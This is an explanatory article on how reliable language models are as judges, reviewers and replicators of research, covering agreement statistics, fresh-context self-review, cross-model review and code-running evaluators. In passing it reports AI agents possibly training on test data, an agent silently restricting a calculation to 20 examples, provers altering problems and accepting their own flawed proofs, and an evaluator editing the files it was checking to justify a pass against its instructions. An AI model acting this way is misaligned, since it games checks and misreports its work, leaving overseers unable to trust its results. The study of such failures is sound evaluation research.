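# How reliable are language models as evaluators of research and experiments?

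## What does a model-based evaluator do, and what would make it reliable?

A model-based evaluator uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to assess research, an experiment or another model's output. These evaluators now review scientific papers, grade attempts to replicate published results, re-run experiments and mark other models' answers on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. An evaluator that gives a verdict or score on one output is called a judge, and one that writes a critique, as a journal referee would, is called a reviewer.

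Model-based evaluators came into use because there is too much to read and the people qualified to read it are expensive. arXiv, the server where many computer scientists and physicists post papers before publication, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) attributes part of the rise to AI tools. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) paid experts about $31 an hour to rank machine-written research reports in sets of three. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes and so cost roughly $25. The model judge in *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI systems try to replicate machine-learning papers, costs about $66 per submission, which is still far less than an expert would cost for the same work.

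In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that the use of language models as evaluators has grown faster than the work of checking them. They say this use is driven partly by the assumptions that models can evaluate at scale and at low cost.

### One experiment from start to finish

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents train small language models. (An agent is a language model that can run commands, write files and search the web on its own.) In one run, the agent, Claude Opus 4.5, was given Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model not yet trained to follow instructions. Its only goal was to make the model score well on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems, and it had ten hours on a single graphics processor. Before training, the agent tested the model on 20 problems, and it solved none. A little over nine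 hours later, the agent measured a score of 37.3% on 150 problems and submitted the result.

The agent's two measurements do not establish that the gain is real, because the agent chose both samples and the samples differ. The benchmark's software therefore tests the submitted model again on questions held back for this purpose. This step does not require a judge for HumanEval, because a program can check whether the code works. But the score cannot show whether the agent cheated, for instance by training the small model on the test questions, so a judge checks for that.

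That judge is another agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. It receives the code from the run and a page of instructions that the researchers wrote. The instructions serve as a rubric, a list of grading criteria, with two items: the training may not use benchmark data, and the agent being judged may not train or submit any model except the one it received. The judge answers each item with a single line of fixed wording, such as "no contamination detected".

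If the judge reports cheating, the run gets the untrained model's score, which here would erase the whole gain. Otherwise, it keeps its measured score. The researchers average the run's score with the results for three other small models. They then combine seven such averages into one number, giving more weight to benchmarks where the developers' own training yields small gains. A competition-mathematics test therefore counts for 0.23 of the total, and a test of calling software functions for 0.07.

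People decided nearly all of this, including the small models, the benchmarks, the time limit, the wording of the criteria, the model that judges, the penalty and the weights. They also selected the test questions. For the medical benchmark, they kept 245, all from conversations of at least five turns and all with particular kinds of rubric. The judge adds only two lines of text, which also depend on how people phrased the question. The instructions forbid training data whose overlap with the test is unclear, but they also require the judge to report no contamination if the arguments against it outweigh the arguments for it. The judge could therefore reach either verdict on a borderline run, and a better model would not fix this.

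Other evaluations divide the work between people and models differently. ScholarQA-CS2, the benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined, uses a language model to draft its rubrics. In *PaperBench*, the judge ranks the submitted files by relevance and then grades from the top ten, so it partly determines what it sees when grading. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, treats automating grading as a separate design decision, because it tempts designers to measure whatever a machine can score easily. The guidance also tells evaluators to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may err in both directions.

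### The main forms of evaluation

The cheating check is a simple form of evaluation in which the judge reads one piece of work and gives a verdict. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls this direct assessment and contrasts it with pairwise comparison, in which the judge reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. *PostTrainBench* uses pairwise comparison for creative writing, where the judge compares the trained model's text with text from a fixed baseline model. Comparison removes the need to define what a score such as 7 out of 10 means. But the judge picks a winner even when both candidates are bad, so winning many comparisons doesn't show that a result is correct.

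Grading by rubric items breaks a large judgement into small ones. In *PaperBench*, the judge decides whether a submission meets each requirement in turn, given the paper, the full rubric, the requirement and selected files from the submission. The results are then combined arithmetically into a score. ScholarQA-CS2, for example, averages four measures: how many of the expected points a report covers, how much of the report stays on the question, and two for whether the citations support the claims. A fault that no rubric item mentions does not lower the score.

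A reviewer reads a manuscript without such a list and writes down whatever seems wrong, so it may catch a fault nobody thought of. Its performance is hard to measure because there is no answer key. One way researchers address this is with a planted error, a known mistake they put into a paper to see whether the review mentions it.

An evaluator can also re-run a paper's code and compare the results with the numbers reported in the paper. This can expose reported numbers that the code does not produce. It does not expose flaws in the experiment's design, because re-running a badly designed experiment gives the same bad result.

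### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the extent to which a judge gives the same verdict when somebody repeats the check on the same work. Validity is the extent to which its verdicts track the quality that the evaluation sets out to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues, who take both terms from the social sciences, link reliability to random error, which scatters the verdicts, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them in one direction. Averaging over many repeats removes most of the random error but none of the systematic error.

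A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One that passes every submission will give the same verdict however many times it is run, however the prompt is worded, and whatever order the submissions come in. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a valid judge's verdict must stay the same when an edit doesn't affect quality and change when an edit does. They tested seven judges of scientific claims, set to comparable levels of consistency. The verdicts stayed the same under about 94% of harmless edits, but changed under only 32% of the edits that altered how far a claim went beyond its evidence.

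The failures also appear under ordinary conditions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found two judges in commercial use that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for self-agreement across repeated runs, yet clearly favored responses based on the order in which they appeared. Agreement between different judges doesn't guarantee valid judgments either. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes three model judges that agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but followed a different pattern from the humans.

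Reliability probably gets so much attention because it is easy to test. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) first checks a judge's consistency, which requires no human labels, and compares the judge with people only if it passes. That order makes sense, since a judge that contradicts itself from one run to the next is wrong at least some of the time. But the second stage needs reference labels, the (usually human) verdicts that the judge is compared against, and producing them takes the expert time that the judge is meant to save.

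### Agreement, kappa and the failures a judge misses

Suppose that experts and a judge each grade the same 100 rubric items, pass or fail. The experts' verdicts serve as the reference labels.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| Experts fail | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

They agree on 75 + 10 = 85 items, so raw agreement is 85%. That sounds good. However, two graders who both pass most things will agree often even if neither looks at the work. If the judge handed out its 85 passes at random, it would match an expert pass on 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% of the items and an expert fail on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3%. Chance alone therefore gives 71%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge has filled:

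κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no agreement beyond chance, so this judge is just under halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues report almost the same figures, 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48, for judges on MT-Bench, a widely used collection of human preferences between chatbot answers. The match is partly coincidence, because they excluded ties from the agreement figure but not from kappa.

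Kappa does not show which kinds of error the judge makes, but the separate rows of the table do. Sensitivity, the share of sound items that the judge passes, is 75 out of 80, or 0.94. Specificity, the share of faulty items that it fails, is 10 out of 20, or 0.50. Specificity is the figure that matters for anyone who wants the judge to catch bad experiments, and here the judge misses half of the faulty items. Overall agreement is still 85% because only a fifth of the items are faulty.

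The overall pass rate also hides this. The judge's pass rate is 85% and the experts' is 80%. The gap is only five points because the five wrong fails cancel half of the ten wrong passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that raw pass rates from an imperfect judge are generally biased in this way. The bias can be corrected if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known.

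Real judges can be just as lopsided. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured one that got 4.72% of its checklist verdicts wrong. It accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1% of the points that were there. Zhu argues that these two error rates, measured against reference labels, describe the judge directly. A gate that relies on this judge lets through more work than it should. *Idea2Plan* (2025) tested several models as graders of research plans and found that all of them also tended to be lenient.

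People who hunt for errors tend to use another pair of terms. Precision is the share of flagged errors that are real. The judge in the table fails 15 items and is right about 10, so its precision is 0.67. Recall is the share of real errors that it flags, 10 out of 20, which is the specificity of 0.50 under another name. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) ≈ 0.57

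The harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two ingredients, so a judge cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.

F1 depends on which verdict counts as "positive". If passes count as positive instead of errors, the same table gives a more flattering result, with a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.91. *Idea2Plan* describes leniency as an excess of false positives, so the F1 of 0.937 for its best judge appears to be calculated on passes too. The judge that passes everything agrees with the experts on 80% of the items and has an F1 on passes of 0.89, only slightly below 0.91, but its kappa and specificity are both 0.

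Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on how common failures are. The two human annotators in *Idea2Plan* agreed on 88.4% of items, not much more than the 85% in the table, yet their kappa was 0.768. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, roughly what an even split between passes and fails would give. When one verdict is very rare, chance agreement is much higher, so kappa can be low even if the raters agree on almost every item. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, reports a kappa of 0.85 for one judge on a type of violation involving file access and −0.02 for the same judge on a type that hardly ever occurs. Kappa would also be −0.02 if experts failed 2 items in 100 and the judge failed 2 different ones, since they would agree on 96% of items and chance predicts 96.08%. The judge would have missed both failures despite the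 high agreement, but two items are too few to conclude that it is unreliable.

What these numbers mean depends on whether the experts are right. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) notes that kappa treats the person as a second rater, while precision and recall treat the person's judgments as correct. If the experts and the judge in the table were swapped, kappa would stay at 0.48, but precision and recall would trade values. The choice of measure matters because experts disagree. In *Idea2Plan*, a third annotator had to settle more than one item in ten. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore compares its judges' kappas with those between pairs of its five human annotators. By that standard, a kappa of 0.48 is poor if experts reach 0.77 with one another, but respectable if they reach only 0.5.

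## What does a fresh context add to a model's review?

A model can review its own work in the conversation that produced it or in a fresh context, which is a new session where somebody pastes in the finished work. Starting a new session takes little effort, and there is good evidence that models rate their own code more accurately in one. It is much less certain that they also find more errors.

### What a new session removes and what it leaves

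A language model writes each word of a review on the basis of all the text in its session. In the original session, that text includes the request, the reasoning along the way, the abandoned attempts and any claims that the work succeeded. In a new session, the reviewer has only the artifact (the finished code, paper or report) and the instructions for reviewing it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, writes the difference as a change in what the findings are conditional on:

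P(findings | artifact) instead of P(findings | artifact, transcript)

A review's findings also depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and on the rubric if there is one. A new session changes neither. A model that learned a wrong rule about when a statistical test applies will use that rule in every session, and a rubric with no item on sample size will still have none.

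Song therefore treats context independence as one of four kinds of independence. A reviewer has context independence if it has no access to the conversation that produced the work, and temporal independence if it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds. It has structural independence if it is not subordinate to the author, and model independence if it is a different model, usually from another developer. A new session provides context and temporal independence but not model independence.

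### Models correcting their own answers

Doubts about self-review go back at least to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers had models answer a question, criticize the answer and answer again, with no outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their software checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once it was right, so the model could not spoil a correct answer. With this check, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the mathematics problems. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

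Those models are now old, and later results are better, at least on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models one round of self-correction. This removed about 66% of the errors on average on logic puzzles whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The gains were smaller on general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, where one model changed 13% of all its answers from right to wrong. No model did that to more than about 2% of its puzzle answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) also reports that newer models increasingly correct themselves, although each further round helps less.

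Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They compared revising an answer with producing a new one, and revision was no better on mathematical multiple-choice questions. All five models got worse on the second pass when guessing the star rating that went with a film review. Human annotators improved on both tasks under the same conditions. Most of the models date from 2024, but two from the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern. Tao and colleagues' explanation is that a second pass brings no new information about the right answer.

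The two results fit together fairly well. A model can check its answer to a logic puzzle by substituting it back in, but it has nothing to check a guessed film rating against. Research contains both kinds of question. Checking whether a column of numbers adds up is like checking the puzzle, while judging whether a control group was adequate is probably closer to guessing the film rating. Having a model review another model's answer doesn't obviously help with the second kind, since models also tended to make other models' film ratings worse. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a fresh attempt, so part of their gain on the other tasks may come from the extra try.

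### The same work in two contexts

None of those experiments shows how the conversation itself affects a review. Measuring that requires a model to review the same work both inside and outside the session that produced it.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with planted errors. Tsui put a wrong step either into the user's message or into the opening of the model's own answer, left everything else identical, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. The gap is what Tsui calls the blind spot:

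Blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60% of the errors in a user's message but only 21% of the same errors in its own answer has a blind spot of 1 − 0.21/0.60 = 65%. The average across 14 openly available models was 64.5%. These models could evidently fix the errors, since they did so when the errors were in a user's message.

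The blind spot seems to come from training rather than from authorship itself. Ordinary training conversations contain almost no examples of someone correcting their own answer partway through. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89%. Reasoning models, which learn to write out long working before they answer, had little or no blind spot. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models regularly questioned earlier steps even without an obvious error, while ordinary models hardly ever did.

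The 64.5% figure also overstates what a fresh context can do, because the models hadn't made those errors themselves. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share of errors that a model has the knowledge to catch. Many of the others may be errors that the model cannot recognize in any session.

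*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a task closer to real review work. Models wrote patches for software problems and rated each patch for correctness on a ten-point scale, and the researchers then ran the software's tests to see which patches worked. Models rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time when they gave the ratings in a new context, 92% when they did so in the turn after writing the patch, and 89% when they did so in the same response. Rating a patch in the context where it was written raised scores mainly for patches that failed.

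Telling a model in a new context that it had written the code made little difference, and allowing more hidden reasoning did not reliably help. The figure stayed at 99% when another model's patch was placed in the conversation as the rater's own work. The drop therefore seems to occur only when the model wrote the code itself and reviews it in the same conversation. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism: agents tended to imitate their own earlier actions in a conversation, whether or not those actions were good. But Khullar and colleagues used short exchanges, and the effect could be larger or smaller in an agent session lasting hours.

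A similar effect occurs with mathematical proofs, and training can reduce it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that a model asked to write a proof and assess it in one response tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. The researchers then trained the model with a reward that gave 76% of the weight to the proof and 24% to an accurate assessment of it. Afterwards, the model could usually identify the real faults in proofs it had failed to complete. Separating the sessions is thus one of several remedies, and it may matter less for models trained this way.

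*RiddleBench* (2025) reports a more dramatic difference, but it is harder to interpret. The model QwQ 32B correctly judged 44.1% of another model's flawed solutions to riddles but only 17.3% of its own. The two sets contained different mistakes, and a model's own mistakes are presumably the ones it is most prone to, which would make them hard to spot in a fresh context too.

### One hundred and fifty planted errors

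*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested reading a document and listing its errors, a broader task than rating a patch. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. One error made a business-day calculator count Saturdays as working days, and another credited a technical standard to the wrong company.

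The same model reviewed every artifact three times under each of four conditions, for a total of 360 reviews. A program matched the findings to the planted errors by location, keywords and error type.

| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one pass | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
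| Sub-agent in a new session | Request and artifact | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second pass | Conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

(Song calculates F1 for each review and then averages, so the last column differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two.)

The fresh session clearly beat the second pass in the same session. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two were equally good, was 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons. The fresh session's leads over the sub-agent (p = 0.057) and over a single same-session review (p = 0.26) were not significant. The single review found slightly more of the planted errors than the fresh session but raised more false alarms.

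The first version of the paper, from March 2026, claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. It tested only the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2%, compared with 25.0% and 23.7% in the next two. The paper also stated that the fresh session ranked first in every run, but the session did so only in the first.

While revising the paper, Song also found a problem with the third run of the single same-session review. The wording of 92% of its findings appeared verbatim in the script that had written the result files, so nobody could confirm that the findings were the model's own output, and Song excluded the run. Its F1 was only 19.4%, against 25.7% and 28.6% for the other two, and including it would have made all three comparisons significant. Much of the original claim therefore depended on one good run of the fresh-session review and this doubtful run of the same-session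 review.

Even the result that survived has a weakness. Song's later paper includes the prompt specified for the second pass, which asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not pointed out before. If the program scored that pass alone, as Song's separate counts for the two passes suggest, the prompt would have lowered the score by steering the model away from errors it had already reported, whatever the effect of the conversation. Language may also have affected the scores, because many of the fresh-session reviews were in English, while the program compared keywords with Korean descriptions.

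### Withholding the request

Song's fresh reviewer saw neither the conversation nor the original request. Without the request, a reviewer has to judge the work itself, rather than tick off the request's points and perhaps overlook a contradiction or false claim that the request didn't cover. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the work does what somebody asked for. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to compare two training methods over five repeated runs, and the agent does one run of each and accurately reports doing so. The report is consistent and contains no false statements, so a reviewer who sees only the report has little reason to object.

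The measured benefit of withholding the request is small. In the later study, Song had three models from other developers review the same 30 artifacts with and without the request. Removing it raised F1 by 3.0 points for the weakest reviewer and 2.2 for the middle one, and lowered it by 0.2 for the strongest. Song did not test these differences for significance, and they change if failed sessions count as zero. The experiment was also unlikely to show the drawback of withholding the request, because the planted errors were in categories such as false facts, contradictions and omissions, and no category covered departures from the request.

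Removing context can hurt performance in other tasks. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) compared answers written with the full conversation to answers written from the user's last message alone. The answers written with the full conversation scored higher in 36.2% of cases and lower in 6.0%. The study didn't test reviewing, but a reviewer might also need information from earlier in the conversation, such as a constraint the user mentioned.

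People who build theorem-proving systems have mostly settled on giving the verifier the original problem but not the conversation that produced the proof. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the failures that led to this design. When one session wrote and verified a proof, it tended to accept its own flawed arguments. Separate calls to the same model avoided sharing the conversation but still often missed subtle flaws. Models also sometimes altered the problem, for example by strengthening an assumption or proving only a special case, so a proof could be valid but for the wrong theorem. The QED verifier therefore receives the proof and the original problem, compares the statement being proved with the original word by word, and sees none of the prover's reasoning.

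With GPT-5.5 as both prover and verifier, this system accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians confirmed all 17. That is impressive for a model checking its own proofs, but the number is small. Even if the 17 were independent, a verifier that was wrong in about 16% of its acceptances would still have about a one in twenty chance of being right on all 17. The count also doesn't show how many sound proofs the verifier rejected. An and colleagues had by then added separate checks on citations and on the structure of each proof, so the result can't be credited to the fresh context alone.

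Other proof systems make similar choices. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in theoretical computer science, three separate sessions of GPT-5.5 each receive only the problem and the final proof, and two of the three must pass it. Verdicts from the search for the proof don't count. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) does give its verifier short records of earlier attempts to refute each step. The verifier is told that an earlier favorable verdict is not a proof and that it must check the result against the original problem as well as for consistency. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025), the verifier checks each solution five times, and the system accepts only solutions that pass every time. Its developers say the verifier seldom misses critical errors but give no figures.

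### Adding a reviewer from another developer

A fresh context doesn't change the model's weights, so the next step is to try a different model. The full design of Song's October 2026 study covers 900 sessions, combining the 360 earlier reviews by Claude with 540 new ones by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Reviewing alone, none of the three new models differed significantly from Claude in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of about 32%, compared with Claude's 28.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest model, scored between 24% and 27%.

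The more interesting result concerns pairs of reviews. The table counts the planted errors that at least one review in each pair found.

| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4, both in fresh sessions | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Claude twice, in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude twice, in the same session | 53 of 150 (35.3%) |
| GPT-5.4 twice, in fresh sessions | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

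The mixed pair found 14 percentage points more of the errors than two fresh reviews by Claude did (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points, p = 0.006). Of the 85 errors the mixed pair found, both reviewers found 35 (41.2%).

Replacing Claude with GPT-5.4 could raise the number of errors found just because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, even if it has no special ability to spot Claude's mistakes. On the 29 artifacts that could be compared (one session failed), the mixed pair of Claude and GPT-5.4 found 82 errors, while two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 points, so mixing models may add nothing once the reviewer is good enough. Claude produced every artifact, so the study can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have the same advantage on its own work. Song proposes an experiment that would settle these questions by varying the author,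 reviewer and context separately.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. Claude's three fresh runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the headline figures are based on the best run. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, while pairs of fresh Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. The mixed pairs look consistently better, but many of these combinations share runs.

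The study gives some idea of how context and model each affect which errors a review finds. Two fresh reviews by Claude shared on average 52.2% of the errors that either found. A fresh review and a same-session review shared 59.9%, so changing the context did not visibly change which errors Claude noticed. The overlap between Claude and GPT-5.4 was lower, at 46.1%. But lower overlap can also result from one reviewer finding more errors than the other, and Song doesn't treat these figures as a test.

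The two models were also not statistically independent. In the headline pair, Claude found 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 42.7%. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have found 64.1% (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427), but they found 56.7%. A different model also makes its own mistakes. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to reflect gaps in their training data, mostly claims that a real tool or feature did not exist.

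Song acknowledges gaps in the records. The 360 Claude reviews ran inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output. In several runs, all 30 files have the same time stamp, and there is no record of the prompts that the sessions actually received. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified rather than clean. GPT-5.4 ran through a tool that could read files in its working folder, and nobody recorded which folder that was. None of its findings mentions the answer key, but this does not rule out that it had access to the key. The matching program counts a finding as a hit if it names the right line, even if it describes some other problem, and Song did not check the matches by hand.

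Song also repeated the comparison of pairs on data from outside the experiment, using ReaLMistake, a public collection of model responses labelled for whether each contains an error. Mixing models raised the share of faulty responses caught by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2, so there was no detectable gain. Song counts this as neither a replication nor a contradiction, because the reviewers in that collection date from early 2024 and only label whole responses as faulty or not.

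## Does running the code make an evaluator more reliable?

A reviewer in a fresh context still has to accept much of what it reads without checking it. If a report gives an accuracy of 72%, the reviewer can assess whether that figure supports the conclusion, but only an evaluator that can run the code can check whether the program produces it. There is good evidence that running the code exposes faults that people overlook, although a close reading of the code could also reveal some of them.

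### Checking the account and checking the experiment

A paper is an account of an experiment. Checking the account means asking whether the conclusions follow from the reported numbers, whether the text agrees with the tables, and whether the described method could answer the question. An account can pass all these checks even if nobody carried out the experiment as described. Checking the experiment means going to the code and data to see what the researchers actually did. (Some reviewers do something similar for mathematics, using computer algebra to redo a derivation.)

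*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer et al., 2026) describes three ways to check a result against the original data. An evaluator can rerun the researchers' code, write new code from the paper's description, or try other reasonable analyses to see whether the result still holds. These checks catch different faults. Rerunning the original code repeats any error caused by a bug, but new code written from the description probably won't contain the same bug. Researchers usually reserve the word "replication" for repeating a study on new data, though many AI papers use it more loosely.

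Public code alone may not show whether an agent computed a number or merely wrote plausible code, because both can leave identical files. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, 83% of the systems release code but only 38% release the random seeds and execution records that would show how a run produced its results.

### How MechEvalAgent works

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that checks both the account of a study and the experiment itself. They tested it on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Claims in the field are often specific enough to test by running the experiment again.

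The evaluator receives a plan, a report, the code, the data and a walkthrough that explains the code. The plan states the goal, hypothesis and intended method, so the evaluator can notice if the researchers switched to a different method without saying so. People seldom publish a plan, so for human-written papers Bai and colleagues extracted one from the paper. Several agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Code, then mark each item on a checklist as pass or fail.

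The agents that check coherence compare the documents with one another. They check that the conclusions match the recorded results, that the code carries out every step of the plan, and that the main results have error bars or a statistical test. If an AI agent did the research, the evaluator also checks that that agent followed its instructions.

Checking reproducibility takes more steps. One agent runs the code block by block and looks for crashes, incorrect calculations and redundant steps. Another repeats the experiment in a fresh session, using the plan and the code but not the report, because a model that knows the expected answer may copy it or work backwards from it. A separate agent then compares the new results with the report. The numbers must be within 5% of the originals, and the conclusions must be the same. The new write-up also must not contain information that the original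 documents don't support, because this could mean that the agent that repeated the experiment relied on memory.

To test generalizability, an agent has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or new data, and the finding passes if it holds in at least one example.

The whole evaluation runs three times, and an item passes only if all three runs pass it. This catches more faults but also rejects more sound work. If a single run wrongly failed 5% of sound items and the runs were independent, the three together would wrongly fail 14%.

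### Results on 30 research outputs

Bai and colleagues tested the evaluator on 30 pieces of research. AI agents produced 20 of them, half by reproducing known results and half by exploring open questions, and human researchers wrote the other ten. Experts checked the same work with the same checklist and took 2.2 hours per piece on average. The evaluator usually needed less than 30 minutes for the agents' work and about an hour for the human-written code.

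The evaluator and the experts agreed on more than 80% of verdicts. The evaluator caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found, and reported 51 more that the experts had not reported. Most of those 51 concerned reproducibility and generalizability, which take people the longest to check.

The evaluator's reliability depends on whether the 51 extra failures it reported are real. If we take the experts' verdicts as correct, its recall is 67/87 = 0.77 and its precision is 67/118 = 0.57, so over 40% of its reported failures would be false alarms. Bai and colleagues instead treat the extra failures as issues that people missed. In some cases they are clearly right. For example, the evaluator reported that an agent had claimed strong support for its hypothesis although the agent's own test gave a result of −4.2%, while the human rater had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

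Other disagreements look more like differences of interpretation. On the item about redundant code, the evaluator and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time, because the evaluator objected to copied blocks of code and the experts didn't. The strict rule for combining runs also contributes to the disagreement. When Bai and colleagues failed an item only if at least two of the three runs failed it, agreement rose to 89.4%. The number of extra issues is also uncertain, because an appendix gives averages per project that add up to about 137, not 51.

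To measure how much running the code helps, Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted evaluators. One saw only the report, and the other saw all the files but could not run anything. Their agreement with the experts averaged only about 45%.

This is weaker evidence for running the code than it seems, because the restricted evaluators disagreed with the experts largely by failing too many items. An evaluator that can't run a program can't confirm that it works, and a pass-or-fail checklist has no option for "unknown". The 45% therefore shows that these evaluators raised many false alarms, but not that they missed more real faults.

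### The replication that gave 0.72

In one case, the replication step exposed a fault in an AI agent's study of how a language model completes acronyms, such as "CEO" for "Chief Executive Officer". The agent identified a circuit, a small group of the model's components that supposedly does this job, and reported a score of 0.66 on a correlation measure. The replicating agent, which had not seen the report, got 0.72. The difference is about 9% of the original value, well over the 5% tolerance, and it appeared in all three runs.

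The cause was a line of code that limited the calculation to the first 20 examples. The original agent had not mentioned this choice. The replicating agent followed the stated instructions and used the full dataset. The human rater had noted no problem.

The full dataset gave a better score than the one reported, so the original agent gained nothing from the shortcut. The difference could easily be due to chance. If each example contributes one data point, a correlation of 0.66 on 20 examples has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.31 to 0.85. The report is still misleading, because a reader would assume the score came from all the data.

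Rerunning the original code would not have revealed this, because the code would have picked the same 20 examples and returned 0.66 again. The discrepancy appeared because the replicating agent followed the written instructions instead of the code. Even then, if the first 20 examples had happened to give 0.70, the item would have passed within the tolerance and the shortcut might have gone unnoticed.

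### How much the agreement shows

Agreement above 80% is weak evidence that MechEvalAgent works. The experts found 87 failures, about three for each piece of research, and roughly 20 checklist items apply to each piece. If each failure is one failed item, the experts passed about 85% of the items, so an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often as MechEvalAgent did. The 67 failures that MechEvalAgent caught are better evidence.

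The experts were three of the paper's own authors, and each piece had only one judge. We therefore don't know how often two experts would have agreed, so there is no human standard to compare the evaluator with. The experts also rated the evaluator's explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for being correct, meaningful and complete. These ratings support many of the extra issues, but the experts had helped to build the system and rated only one of its three runs.

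Using the same checklist probably raised agreement too, since the experts and the evaluator were looking for the same things. Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that the evaluator seems to find even more issues without the checklist, because it can explore more of the work. They kept the checklist to compare verdicts systematically, but the comparison can't measure how much the evaluator or the experts missed outside it.

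Bai and colleagues report other weaknesses. Pass-or-fail items force a verdict even when the evidence is mixed, and the evaluator tended to pass ambiguous cases. In early tests, it sometimes justified a pass by editing the files it was checking, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to the files and tracked changes, but it still occasionally altered code it was supposed to copy and run unchanged.

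The replication test also uses the same model that produced the AI-written research, so it may repeat that model's mistakes even in a fresh session. Bai and colleagues suggest trying a mix of models and warn that passing their evaluation does not guarantee high quality.

### What other reruns have exposed

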